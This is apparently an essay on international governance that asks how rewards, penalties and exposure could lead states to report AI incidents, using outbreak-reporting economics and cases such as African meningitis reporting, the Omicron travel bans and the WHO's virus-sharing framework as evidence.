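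Two complications make a reward less effective than the rule suggests. First, outsiders might send help once the incident came out, even if the state hadn't reported it. A state that stayed silent would then still get help with probability q, so only (1 − q)S would count in favour of reporting. Second, the official who decides whether to report may be the one who would take the blame, and that official's C may be much larger than the country's.

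### A game of outbreak reporting

The best-developed theory of this decision concerns disease. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model it as a game with three players: a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners as a group, and the World Health Organization (WHO). The moves come in this order:

1. The WHO offers to subsidise the country's surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to add.
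2. An outbreak may occur. If it does, the country detects it with a probability that rises with total spending.
3. A country that has detected an outbreak decides whether to report it.
4. If it reports, the WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out.
5. The outbreak may grow into an epidemic, which is less likely if help has arrived.

Only the country knows its own risk of an outbreak, how much it spends looking for one and what it has found. The others know only how risk varies across countries. The country can prove that it has found an outbreak, but not that its risk is low, because a negative test is easy to fake.

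In the basic version, the country reports if sanctions would harm it no more than help would benefit it. The benefit of help is the reduction in the probability of an epidemic, multiplied by the deaths an epidemic would cause at home. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an epidemic would do 40 units of harm at home and help cuts its probability from 0.4 to 0.2. The benefit of help is then 8 units. If sanctions would do 10 units of harm, the country does not report, even though foreigners may die as a result.

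Malani and Laxminarayan's earlier draft of 2006 adds that help is a weaker incentive for a country with its own medical resources, and for a government that cares little about its people's welfare or heavily discounts the future. Similarly, an AI laboratory's engineers may know more about its model than any foreign expert sent to help. S would then be small, and something else would have to make up the difference for the state to report.

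In this game, the WHO can't credibly threaten to withhold help from a country that reports late or grudgingly, because everyone knows it will help once lives are at stake. It also can't promise light sanctions, because trading partners set those to protect themselves. A group of states that offered containment experts in return for AI warnings would be in a similar position. It could deliver the experts but couldn't stop a rival from banning the reporting country's models.

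### Why some sanctions encourage reporting

Trading partners sometimes impose sanctions before a country reports an outbreak. American beef exports fell by 80% in 2003 after mad cow disease was discovered in the United States, even though no people were infected. Malani and Laxminarayan call measures based on fear of an outbreak "preemptive" sanctions, and find that they encourage reporting. A country that has already lost trade because others suspect an outbreak has less to lose by confirming it. In the example above, if suspicion has already caused losses of 3, a report adds only 7. Help is worth 8, so the country now reports.

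The reporting rule can take this in with one more term. Let K be the cost that suspicion imposes on a silent state for as long as its secret holds. The condition becomes

R + S + qP > (1 − q)(C − K).

If K is 20, the frontier state in the second row of the table needs a reward of 19.5 instead of 33.5. Other countries could create such a cost by, for example, keeping a frontier state's models out of their hospitals and power grids until its government shared incident data. But when the state reports, the cost has to end or merge into the cost of disclosure. A restriction that stayed in place on top of the penalties that follow disclosure would give the state no reason to report.

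A promise not to punish states that report lowers C, which makes reporting more attractive. A promise of leniency toward all states, whether or not they report, would also lower K and might leave reporting no more attractive than before.

Better detection technology makes a report more convincing, so trading partners respond to it more harshly. It also makes the absence of a report more reassuring, so they relax their precautions against countries that stay silent. Both changes widen the gap between C and K. Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that better tests can reduce reporting and the effort countries put into looking, and could even lead to more deaths, though they stress that this might not happen. Reducing false alarms has an offsetting benefit, because a false alarm brings sanctions but no useful help. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI find the Medicare break-in sooner, but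 it would not by itself have made the company quicker to tell Australia.

Unofficial information seems to do less damage to the incentive to report. The WHO follows rumours, local news reports and online chat. According to Malani and Laxminarayan's 2006 draft, 31 of 40 rumours the WHO checked in early 2004 were false, but they argued that even false rumours could be useful because they raise suspicion of silent countries and so give those countries a reason to let inspectors in. The published version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), more cautiously describes informal surveillance as an important but imperfect channel that is less likely than better testing to discourage disclosure. A credible rumour increases the harm a country suffers by staying silent, which a better official test reduces.

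Security researchers, journalists and intelligence services could do the same job for AI, raising both q and K. But false rumours would be harder to tolerate. A mistaken report of bird flu costs poultry producers sales, whereas a mistaken report that a rival's AI agent is inside a power grid could provoke retaliation.

These arguments are theoretical, but *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) found that countries reported meningitis less when reporting had worse consequences for them, and more once it could bring them vaccines.

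### When silence looks like bad news

K depends on what outsiders infer when a state says nothing. Under certain conditions, they should infer the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie, and buyers know the seller has counted. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. A label reading "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label, so sellers disclose everything, a result economists call unravelling.

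In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that the result requires the buyer to be able to check both the facts and a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

If governments were in the apple seller's position, no reward would be necessary. States with clean records would prove they were clean, states with minor incidents would prove the incidents were minor, and everyone would assume the worst about states that stayed silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises two reasons why unravelling may be incomplete. First, disclosure itself may have drawbacks, as it plainly does here, so a state whose news is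 only slightly better than others fear would rather stay silent than accept those drawbacks to correct them. Second, outsiders may not know whether a state has anything to disclose.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) find that full disclosure can occur even when disclosing is costly, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly likely. That condition might hold for AI incidents, since the worst incident a silent state could be hiding is very bad. But they also find that disclosure falls as the costs rise, and the costs for a frontier state are high.

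Uncertainty about what the sender knows is the bigger problem for AI. Dye (1985) introduced this idea in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which asks why company managers withhold news that would move the share price but not the company's earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a sender in Dye's setting may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. A sender with bad evidence can therefore withhold it and appear to have none.

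The apple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, buyers pay for the number they expect, and only half of all sellers have counted their apples. Some unlabelled boxes then belong to sellers who haven't counted, and these hold 50 apples on average. The rest belong to sellers who have counted and chosen not to disclose a low number. Buyers will pay for about 41 apples in an unlabelled box, and sellers who have counted fewer than that will leave their boxes unlabelled. If nine in ten sellers have counted, the figure drops to about 24.

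Governments can plausibly claim not to know about AI incidents because domestic reporting rules leave many gaps. If a government reports nothing, there may have been no incident, officials may not have heard about one, or they may know about one and prefer not to disclose it.

The claim becomes weaker if outsiders can tell whether information has arrived. Dye shows in a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that a firm withholds less news as investors become more likely to learn whether it has received any. A government would likewise withhold less if its regulator promptly published the number of incident reports received, without their contents. Domestic reporting duties would then both inform the government and make its silence harder to excuse.

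Even governments well placed to doubt another state's silence may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments get little feedback about incidents that others have successfully hidden, so they may be slow to learn to distrust silence.

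Audits can restart unravelling. In the 2006 draft, the WHO offers to inspect countries and vouch for those that are safe. Suppose four countries have outbreak risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and trading partners, unable to tell them apart, treat each as having the average risk of 35%. The two safest countries accept an audit because their risks are below that average. The average risk of the remaining two is then 55%, so the 40% country accepts an audit as well, and trading partners can infer that the last country is the riskiest. This example assumes that inspectors never miss an outbreak. According to the draft, imperfect inspection can slow the process, and the WHO may lack the money and staff for wide-ranging checks.

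Even with only two frontier states, one could put pressure on the other by going first. If the United States let outsiders inspect its companies' incident records, China's refusal to do the same would look worse, and vice versa. The obstacle is that an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has had no serious incident has probably seen much of what the laboratory wants to protect, whereas an audit of a poultry farm reveals much less.

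### Paying for reports and paying for promises

A state can't report what it hasn't found, so a reward also affects how hard it looks for incidents. In Malani and Laxminarayan's game, a country that gains more from reporting spends more on surveillance. This applies when the country is free to stay silent and receives the benefit only after it reports.

The effect can reverse if the state receives the reward first, in return for a commitment to report. Take the poor state from the table, with a reward of 6 and help worth 2. If partners give the reward only after a report, finding and reporting an incident leaves the state at 6 + 2 − 10 = −2. If it never looks, the incident has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, in which case the state loses 10, for an average of −3. It faces no penalty for concealment because it concealed nothing. Looking is therefore worth a little effort. But if partners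 have already given the reward and the state must report whatever it finds, finding the incident leads to 2 − 10 = −8, compared with an average of −3 for not looking, so the state is better off not looking.

The 2006 draft finds that countries that would rather not report still take surveillance subsidies that give the WHO access to the results. They then cut their own spending by more than the subsidy adds, unless the subsidy is larger than what they would have spent alone. Unconditional subsidies replace a country's own spending almost dollar for dollar and don't change its decision to report.

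*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds a related temptation in a more general setting. A sender who can choose whether to disclose evidence would like to commit to learning nothing, and does learn nothing if evidence is expensive enough. A government that wanted to avoid awkward duties to its neighbours could likewise stay ignorant by asking its AI companies fewer questions. This problem would be greatest if the government received long-term compute access in return for a treaty promise, and smaller if it were paid for each verified warning.

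A penalty for concealment has the same weakness if it applies only to states that knew. The alternative is to penalise any state that suffers a disaster without having given warning, whatever it knew. According to the 2006 draft, this encourages surveillance as well as reporting, but it may look unfair to a country that searched honestly and missed the outbreak. It is also hard to carry out, because few governments want to punish a country in the middle of an epidemic, and a penalty adds little for a country that has already lost its trade. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom the draft cites, suggest lighter penalties for those who report themselves. In the rule's terms, this creates P by lowering C for honest states, which may be easier than raising the punishment for dishonest ones.

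Help and rewards can also make a state less careful. Resources (2009), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a separate model by Malani and Laxminarayan in which countries that can control outbreaks well do less to prevent them, much as banks that expect a rescue take more risks. A simple safeguard is to keep the reward, R, below C, so that a state still loses by having an incident. Without help, the frontier state in the second row needs a reward above 33.5 to report, so a reward between 33.5 and 50 would lead it to report without making incidents profitable.

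### Why a fixed reward may miss the worst incidents

Governments would probably have to agree on the size of a reward before an incident, but a state's loss from disclosure would depend on the incident. Suppose partners promise a frontier state 10 for any report, help is worth nothing to it, q is 0.3 and P is 5. The state will report an incident if its loss from disclosure is less than about 16, and hide it otherwise. The partners would learn about minor break-ins but not about the theft of the state's best model.

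In Malani and Laxminarayan's game, however, a deadlier epidemic also makes help more valuable, so a country reports once the expected death toll passes a threshold, provided that sanctions don't rise just as fast. In the example where suspicion had brought the extra cost of reporting down to 7 and help cut the probability of an epidemic by 0.2, the threshold is 7/0.2, or 35. Severe incidents may also be harder to hide, which raises q.

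Which force is stronger depends on the kind of AI incident. If a model is spreading through the country's own networks and foreigners hold something needed to stop it, S grows with the danger, and the worst incidents could be the most likely to prompt a call for help. If a model's weights are stolen, however, the thief and most of the victims may be abroad, so help at home prevents little of the harm, while the embarrassment and the strategic loss grow with the quality of the model.

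Partners could promise more for worse incidents, but the sums might become too large to be believable, and states would have a reason to exaggerate. The separate model in Resources suggests a cheaper option, which is to adjust the sanctions. If sanctions are proportional to the size of an outbreak when the country reports it, an early report brings lighter sanctions than a late one. For AI, a government that reports a theft on the first day would face much lighter sanctions than one that waits until somebody has used the stolen model.

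## Has outside help made governments report disease outbreaks?

In one well-documented case, outside help probably did make governments report outbreaks. More African governments reported meningitis once a report could bring them vaccine. These were mostly poor states that needed vaccine to stop an outbreak, so a reward was unusually likely to work.

### Meningitis in Africa

Laxminarayan and colleagues studied how 54 African countries reported bacterial meningitis to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. Two outside events in that period changed the countries' incentives to report.

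A Saudi vaccination rule gave governments a reason not to report meningitis. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca and Medina, Saudi Arabia began in 1988 to require all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers from affected countries. Enforcement was loose, but Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries with known meningitis, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

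The other event created a reward. After a large epidemic in 1996, the WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. By 2014, the group had channelled nearly 30 million doses.

For each country and year, the team noted whether the government had reported any cases and whether that had changed since the year before. They compared the average change across three periods, leaving out the transitional years 1988 and 1996. Their fixed-effects regression gives each country its own baseline, so lasting differences between countries cannot explain the result. They used measles, which neither policy concerned, as a comparison. They used the data from before 1980 only to sort countries by how much meningitis they had.

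The table shows the yearly change in the share of countries reporting, in percentage points, relative to the trend before 1988.

| | Saudi requirement, 1989–95 | Vaccine supply, 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |
| Meningitis, countries more than 1% Muslim | −5.4 | +5.3 |
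| Meningitis, other countries | −2.4 (not significant) | +13.5 |

Together, these yearly changes imply that about 19 fewer of the 54 countries reported meningitis in 1995 than in 1988, and about 20 more in 2002 than in 1996. The evidence that the reward increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the deterrent reduced it, because the fall after 1988 is only marginally significant when measles is the comparison. The split by religion proves little, since the sample sizes imply that the last row covers only six countries.

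The countries that responded most were those with little meningitis. The 21 countries of the "meningitis belt" reported four and a half times as many cases per country in 1966–79 as the rest of Africa. Outside the belt, the number of countries reporting fell steeply after 1988 and jumped after 1996. Inside it, the fall was much smaller. The team's explanation is that Saudi officials would not have believed a country with regular epidemics that suddenly reported none, so such a country gained little by staying silent.

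Frontier states look more like the countries outside the belt in this respect. Outsiders have no long record of AI incidents from which to estimate how many to expect, so they could believe Washington or Beijing had none if neither reported any. A reward could therefore induce reporting, but it would have to outweigh a different deterrent from the one in Africa, which was a loosely enforced vaccination rule.

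### Was it the vaccine?

Laxminarayan and colleagues could observe reports but not the outbreaks behind them. If the Saudi rule led more people to get vaccinated, there may have been less meningitis to report after 1988. They answer that vaccination should then have reduced reporting in the worst-affected countries too, but reporting fell much less there. Likewise, the vaccine supplied after 1996 should have reduced meningitis, but more countries reported it.

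This is less convincing for the rise after 1996. The reward followed a large epidemic, after which more countries may have had cases, or more doctors may have been looking for them. A comparison with measles would not detect either change. The WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis along with the vaccine scheme. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, but reporting rose more outside it. However, in an average year between 1966 and 1979, 82% of belt countries already reported cases, compared with 65% of the others, so the belt had less room to improve. They also caution that their observational study cannot prove causality.

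The yearly data also show only whether a government reported at all, not whether it reported sooner. Timing matters for AI incidents because a warning about stolen model weights could lose most of its value in a week.

Countries with few cases responded most, even though a handful of cases did not qualify a country for vaccine. They may have started counting cases so that they could prove an epidemic if one came. That would fit Malani and Laxminarayan's prediction that a country looks harder for outbreaks when it gains more from reporting them, but the data can't confirm it.

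Even if the vaccine explains the whole rise, it was an unusual reward, because reporting countries lacked it and it became more valuable as the outbreak got worse. In the reporting rule, it was mostly S (help that averts harm at home) rather than R (a separate payment). The study mentions similar improvements in reporting after vaccines became available for yellow fever and for rinderpest, a cattle disease, but those rewards were also remedies for the disease being reported. None of this is evidence that a government would report a disease in return for something unrelated to it, as compute would be for a state reporting a stolen model.

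### What a report can cost

A country that reports an outbreak can lose far more in trade than any help on offer is worth. The Canadian beef industry lost $1 billion after the United States banned its products over mad cow disease in 2003, according to a chapter in the US National Research Council's *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009). The chapter describes medical assistance as often worth several orders of magnitude less than sanctions cost, but it also describes help with controlling an outbreak as perhaps the most important outside motive for prompt reporting. Both can be true if help matters mainly to countries that can't contain an outbreak alone and export little that others might ban.

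Fear of such losses seems to delay reports. According to the National Research Council, bird flu was unofficially known in Indonesia in August 2003, but the government did not declare it until 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia all declared outbreaks in the 17 days before that. The disease is very unlikely to have reached all five countries in the same month. The Council attributes the delays partly to weak laboratories and partly to political pressure over lost poultry sales and tourism. The close timing of the declarations also suggests that reporting costs a country less once a neighbour has reported, because buyers already suspect the whole region.

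*Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, finds that states delayed partly because they were unwilling to report, not only because they were unable to. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists named shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment as major obstacles at the local level. Paying for laboratories helps with those shortages but doesn't reduce governments' fear of sanctions if they report an outbreak.

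In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) shares Malani and Laxminarayan's doubt that other states can remove that fear by promising restraint. Southern Africa's experience in 2021 supports this doubt.

### The Omicron travel bans

On 25 November 2021 South Africa's health minister and a team of scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus, soon named Omicron. Britain suspended flights the same day. The next day the US president suspended entry for non-citizens who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries, according to *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*, a US public health report.

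Schermerhorn, Case and colleagues collected 221 national travel policies from the three weeks after Omicron's discovery (*Fifteen Days in December*, 2022). Almost all the countries that banned entry or flights targeted the same seven southern African states, despite WHO advice against travel bans, and kept doing so after the variant was spreading elsewhere. Only four countries lifted their entry bans entirely within the three weeks. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" (quoted in Quartz, *Omicron travel bans penalize South Africa for being transparent*).

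The bans also delayed the assistance that a country is supposed to receive when it reports an outbreak, even if it faces some sanctions too. *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* (Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Californian institute could not send laboratory reagents to the University of Cape Town, where scientists needed them to study the variant.

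Moodley and colleagues worry that the episode will discourage people from sharing data in future. One of them led the team that identified Omicron, so they have a stake in the matter, and they don't show that anyone has since withheld a variant. South Africa's own behaviour is evidence against this worry. When it announced Omicron, many of the travel bans imposed after it discovered the beta variant a year earlier were still in force, so it had good reason to expect more, but it reported anyway. Scientific norms may have outweighed the likely sanctions, as may the prospect that another country would soon find a variant that had already spread abroad. Staying silent would not have fully protected South Africa either, since some governments banned travellers from Nigeria and Egypt after finding Omicron in people arriving from there, not because those countries had reported cases.

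### Making silence more costly

The WHO has had more success with exposing outbreaks, at least with some states. Before 2005 its practice was to publish nothing about an outbreak without the affected country's consent. On 27 November 2002 a monitoring system that scans online news picked up signs of what turned out to be SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease, in southern China. Beijing dismissed the WHO's first request for information. After a second request in February, it confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control and refused an on-site investigation. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March 2003, three and a half months after the first signs. Joint investigation is one of the benefits proposed for states that report AI incidents, but Beijing evidently wanted to avoid a visit from foreign experts.

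In 2005, WHO members agreed rules that let the organisation publish information about an outbreak without the affected state's consent. The rules took effect in 2007. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) models how this affected different states' reporting. In the model, powerful countries send more help and impose fewer bans when an outbreak hits a state they have close ties with, because cutting it off would hurt them too. Such a state therefore reports willingly. An isolated state in the model expects bans and little help, so it reports only if the WHO would reveal the outbreak anyway.

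Ge tests this on 2,874 WHO outbreak notices, using votes in the UN General Assembly to measure each country's political distance from the United States. After the reform, notices rose more for distant states than for close ones. For a country with one notice a year, which is about average, each extra point of distance was associated with roughly 0.15 to 0.8 more notices a year, depending on the statistical controls. Distance from China or Russia had no such effect.

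The WHO could now post notices that a government had never confirmed, so the count might rise even if governments became no more candid. But Ge finds the same pattern after dropping notices with no sign of government cooperation. The effect of the new rules is harder to separate from the shock of SARS, because Ge dates the reform from 2005, two years before it took legal effect.

The result fits the reporting rule, in which a higher chance of exposure can encourage reporting more than a larger reward does. But the model assumes that the WHO already knows about the outbreak, and no international body has comparable knowledge of what happens in AI laboratories. The model also implies that offers of help persuade friends more easily than rivals. China would have more reason than Japan to doubt that an American-led group would respond to its report with engineers rather than sanctions.

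### Rich states

No published study appears to show a rich state reporting an outbreak sooner because help was available. Research on outbreak reporting mostly covers poorer regions. Of the 347 outbreaks counted in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, 54% were in Africa and 7% in Europe.

The closest evidence concerns bird flu. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (Vercher, Pleydell and colleagues, 2026) analyses 12,166 outbreaks in 32 European countries between 2006 and 2023. The median time from the suspected start of an outbreak to an international report was 10 days, but 1% of reports took more than 163 days. Countries with higher incomes reported faster, but those with more stable politics and less corruption reported more slowly, which the researchers could not fully explain. Reports were much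 rarer at weekends, so staffing probably accounts for some of the delay. The study did not measure outside help, so it can't show whether help would have made a difference. The researchers withheld the countries' names partly because identifying the slow ones could lead to trade barriers, so even rich states apparently have reason to fear disclosing their reporting delays.

Rich states sometimes report disease at great cost, even when they expect no help. The National Research Council cites the American government's willingness to report a single case of mad cow disease, and suggests that countries do this to protect a reputation for reliability. That reputation is most valuable to a country that expects to keep selling to the buyers it warned, whether it sells beef or AI models.

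## Does the exchange of virus samples for vaccines carry over to AI?

A 2011 agreement on influenza is a precedent for rewarding states that share something dangerous. Countries send samples of dangerous flu viruses to an international network of laboratories, and companies that use the network promise vaccine and pay money in return. Each side has a reason to trade, because the country with the virus usually can't make the vaccine and the companies that can make it don't have the virus. A frontier state with an AI incident usually has both the dangerous model and the means of stopping it, so it has less reason to make such a trade.

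### Indonesia's refusal

By 2007 H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had been sending patient samples to the WHO's influenza network, whose laboratories needed them to track changes in the virus. It stopped in December 2006 to protest against the cost of commercial vaccines made from such viruses, according to *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Irwin's *Indonesia and Global Health Diplomacy* adds that the government worried about scientists in rich countries taking out patents based partly on Indonesian strains.

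Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, told Butler (2007) in a Q&A for *Nature* that the WHO's network was unfair and opaque. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes her prediction that in a pandemic "they survive and we die." Indonesia was willing to share viruses only if every country had an equal chance of getting vaccine and antiviral drugs.

In February 2007 Indonesia agreed in a joint statement with the WHO to start sharing virus samples again. It was still withholding them in August, when David Heymann, a senior WHO official, accused it of endangering global health security. A large meeting in November did not settle the dispute. Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues gave Indonesia's side in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). According to CIDRAP's summary, *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*,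 they defended each country's right to decide whether to share, and thought the November meeting had at least acknowledged a "breakdown of trust". The WHO's members adopted new rules, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, in May 2011, more than four years after Indonesia stopped sharing samples.

### What the companies give

The Framework has two standard contracts and a levy. Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 covers laboratories inside the network that pass viruses to one another. Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2) covers companies and research institutions that receive viruses from the network. The WHO's question-and-answer page, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, describes SMTA2 as a legally binding advance supply contract.

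Under the WHO's *SMTA 2*, a company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two commitments from a menu. The first option is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it is produced. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, says in its note *Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023) that vaccine makers usually combine donated doses with doses reserved for the WHO to buy.

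The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) reproduces a 2019 amendment clarifying that some companies need a contract even if they use the network's viruses only indirectly. The Framework's terms are much weaker between pandemics, when governments are asked only to urge manufacturers to set aside some vaccine for developing countries.

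The levy is a yearly cash payment from makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network. It pays for preparing countries for a pandemic, responding to one, and the Framework's own staff, according to the WHO's progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025). *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) says the levy has funded laboratories, medicines regulators and pandemic planning, among other things, and acknowledges that the money is limited and only supplements other sources.

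The WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* gives the results to date:

| Benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
| SMTA2 contracts signed | more than 100 |
| Share of future pandemic vaccine production | about 11% |
| Antiviral treatment courses | up to 5 million |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 |
| Levy collected | $350 million |
| Countries supported | 86 |

The levy comes to roughly $23 million a year. The promise of vaccines is untested, because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so no manufacturer has had to hand over doses during one. Governments might stop manufacturers from doing so, since some invoked national security to keep supplies at home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

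These figures count benefits and do not show whether countries now share viruses sooner or more often. The African meningitis study is stronger evidence that a reward changes what states do, because it at least measured reporting.

The Framework also does little to reward the particular country that shares a sample. Its planned vaccine stockpile is for countries that are affected or have too little vaccine, whether or not they supplied the virus, so a government that held back a sample could still hope for doses. In the reporting rule, the Framework adds little to R for any single sample. It looks more like a way to keep poorer countries in the network at all, after Indonesia had put their participation in doubt.

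### A sample is not a warning

Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples from laboratories abroad, but the world still knew that people there were dying. CIDRAP and Butler both reported in 2007 that it had the most human deaths from the virus. Countries can prepare once they are warned, but they need samples to test whether existing drugs still work or to begin making a vaccine.

Virus samples and AI incident reports also differ in how a government can bargain over them. Indonesia could announce that it had samples and keep its leverage for as long as it withheld them. A government can't do this with a secret AI incident, because offering to reveal something serious in return for compute already gives away much of the warning. Partners would therefore have to fix the reward in advance, and it might be too small for the worst incidents.

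A vaccine company can turn a virus sample into a product and sell it, so it can afford a levy. Nobody earns money in this way from a bare warning about an AI system, so governments would have to pay for it out of their own budgets. The closest equivalent to vaccine makers is security companies that build defences from records of attacks, but they would want those records rather than a bare warning.

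Those records are probably the best equivalent of a virus sample. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email was the warning, but Australian officials needed the company's records to make sense of it. Logs, attack code and technical explanations remain useful after the first alert, and a government can disclose that it has them without handing them over. An exchange modelled on the one for influenza might therefore work better for the investigation that follows a warning than for the warning itself.

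### The unfinished pandemic agreement

The WHO's members are trying to extend the bargain from influenza to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, calls for participating manufacturers to offer the WHO about 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them during a pandemic emergency. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production and sell the rest of the offered share at affordable prices. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), which would set out how the exchange works.

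WHO member states missed a May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. They now have until May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Nine rounds of talks had produced no agreement by mid-November, although the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to the Austrian agency report *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026). More rounds should follow from January to March.

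The main dispute is over a standard contract that groups representing more than 80 developing countries want companies to sign before they receive any pathogen or its genetic sequence. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, gives the groups' terms. Besides the share of pandemic production, companies would pay up to 1.5% of annual gross revenue from each resulting product or service, and would reserve 20% of production at not-for-profit prices in international emergencies that fall short of a pandemic.

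The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia, now speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

The sides also disagree about how companies should get access to samples and data. African governments want countries or regions to hold these themselves and share them only with companies that have signed a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU prefers a "hybrid" system, in which some laboratories could share through open databases without conditions and others through restricted ones. South Centre predicts that companies would use the open route whenever they could and ignore samples from countries that insisted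 on contracts. The sides have moved slightly closer on timing. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that the EU has partly accepted that some benefits should begin before an emergency becomes a pandemic.

The dispute most relevant to AI is about warnings. Many governments, especially in developed countries, want states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and to share samples afterwards on request. Others want to assess the risk first, because a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate threat to people. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports broad agreement on the steps, including notification, but none on whether they should be legal duties. That will depend on the benefits offered.

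International health rules oblige states to report some outbreaks whether or not they get anything in return, but notification has become part of the bargaining over virus samples. A frontier AI state might similarly come to expect compute or technical assistance for warnings it would once have given unconditionally, such as a call to explain that a runaway agent is not an attack. Partners could limit this risk by rewarding only technical records, or only reports of incidents they were unlikely to discover themselves.

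Meanwhile, the United States had signed bilateral deals with nearly three dozen countries by late April 2026. Those countries would share pathogen samples and data with the American government in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute warns in Health Policy Watch that such deals can weaken a common system by giving states a way around it.

They also provide evidence, which the meningitis study could not, that governments will accept a reward other than the remedy for the disease. But this is weak support for offering compute to a frontier state. The countries that signed generally needed the aid, and they promised samples, not early reports of their own failures. It is also too soon to know whether they will keep the promise when an outbreak is embarrassing.

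### How much leverage does a sample give?

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) presents Knowledge Ecology International's view that the negotiators have chosen the wrong incentive. A company will accept burdensome obligations in return for a virus only if it can't get the virus elsewhere on easier terms, and often it can. The virus that causes COVID-19, for example, spread so widely that samples were easy to obtain. The annex would not stop countries from sharing viruses outside the system, and many have already agreed to do so.

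Love also objects that conditions on the use of genetic sequences make it harder for scientists to combine the sequences with other data, which slows research when speed matters most. Love adds that it may be impossible to prove which sequences a company used. An AI model that designs a drug may have learned from millions of viral sequences, and nobody can isolate the contribution of one sample from one country.

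Knowledge Ecology International's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* proposes attaching the obligation to the right to sell instead. Every government in the agreement would require a manufacturer to show a contract with the WHO before registering or selling a pandemic product in its country, whether or not the company had used a shared sample. Even if a company found another source of a virus, it would have no substitute for a large country's permission to sell there.

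Love admits that governments could ignore the rule and that it would work only if enough of them took part. Some negotiators oppose it because they don't want to enforce it or doubt that others will. Market access might also give other states some leverage over AI companies.

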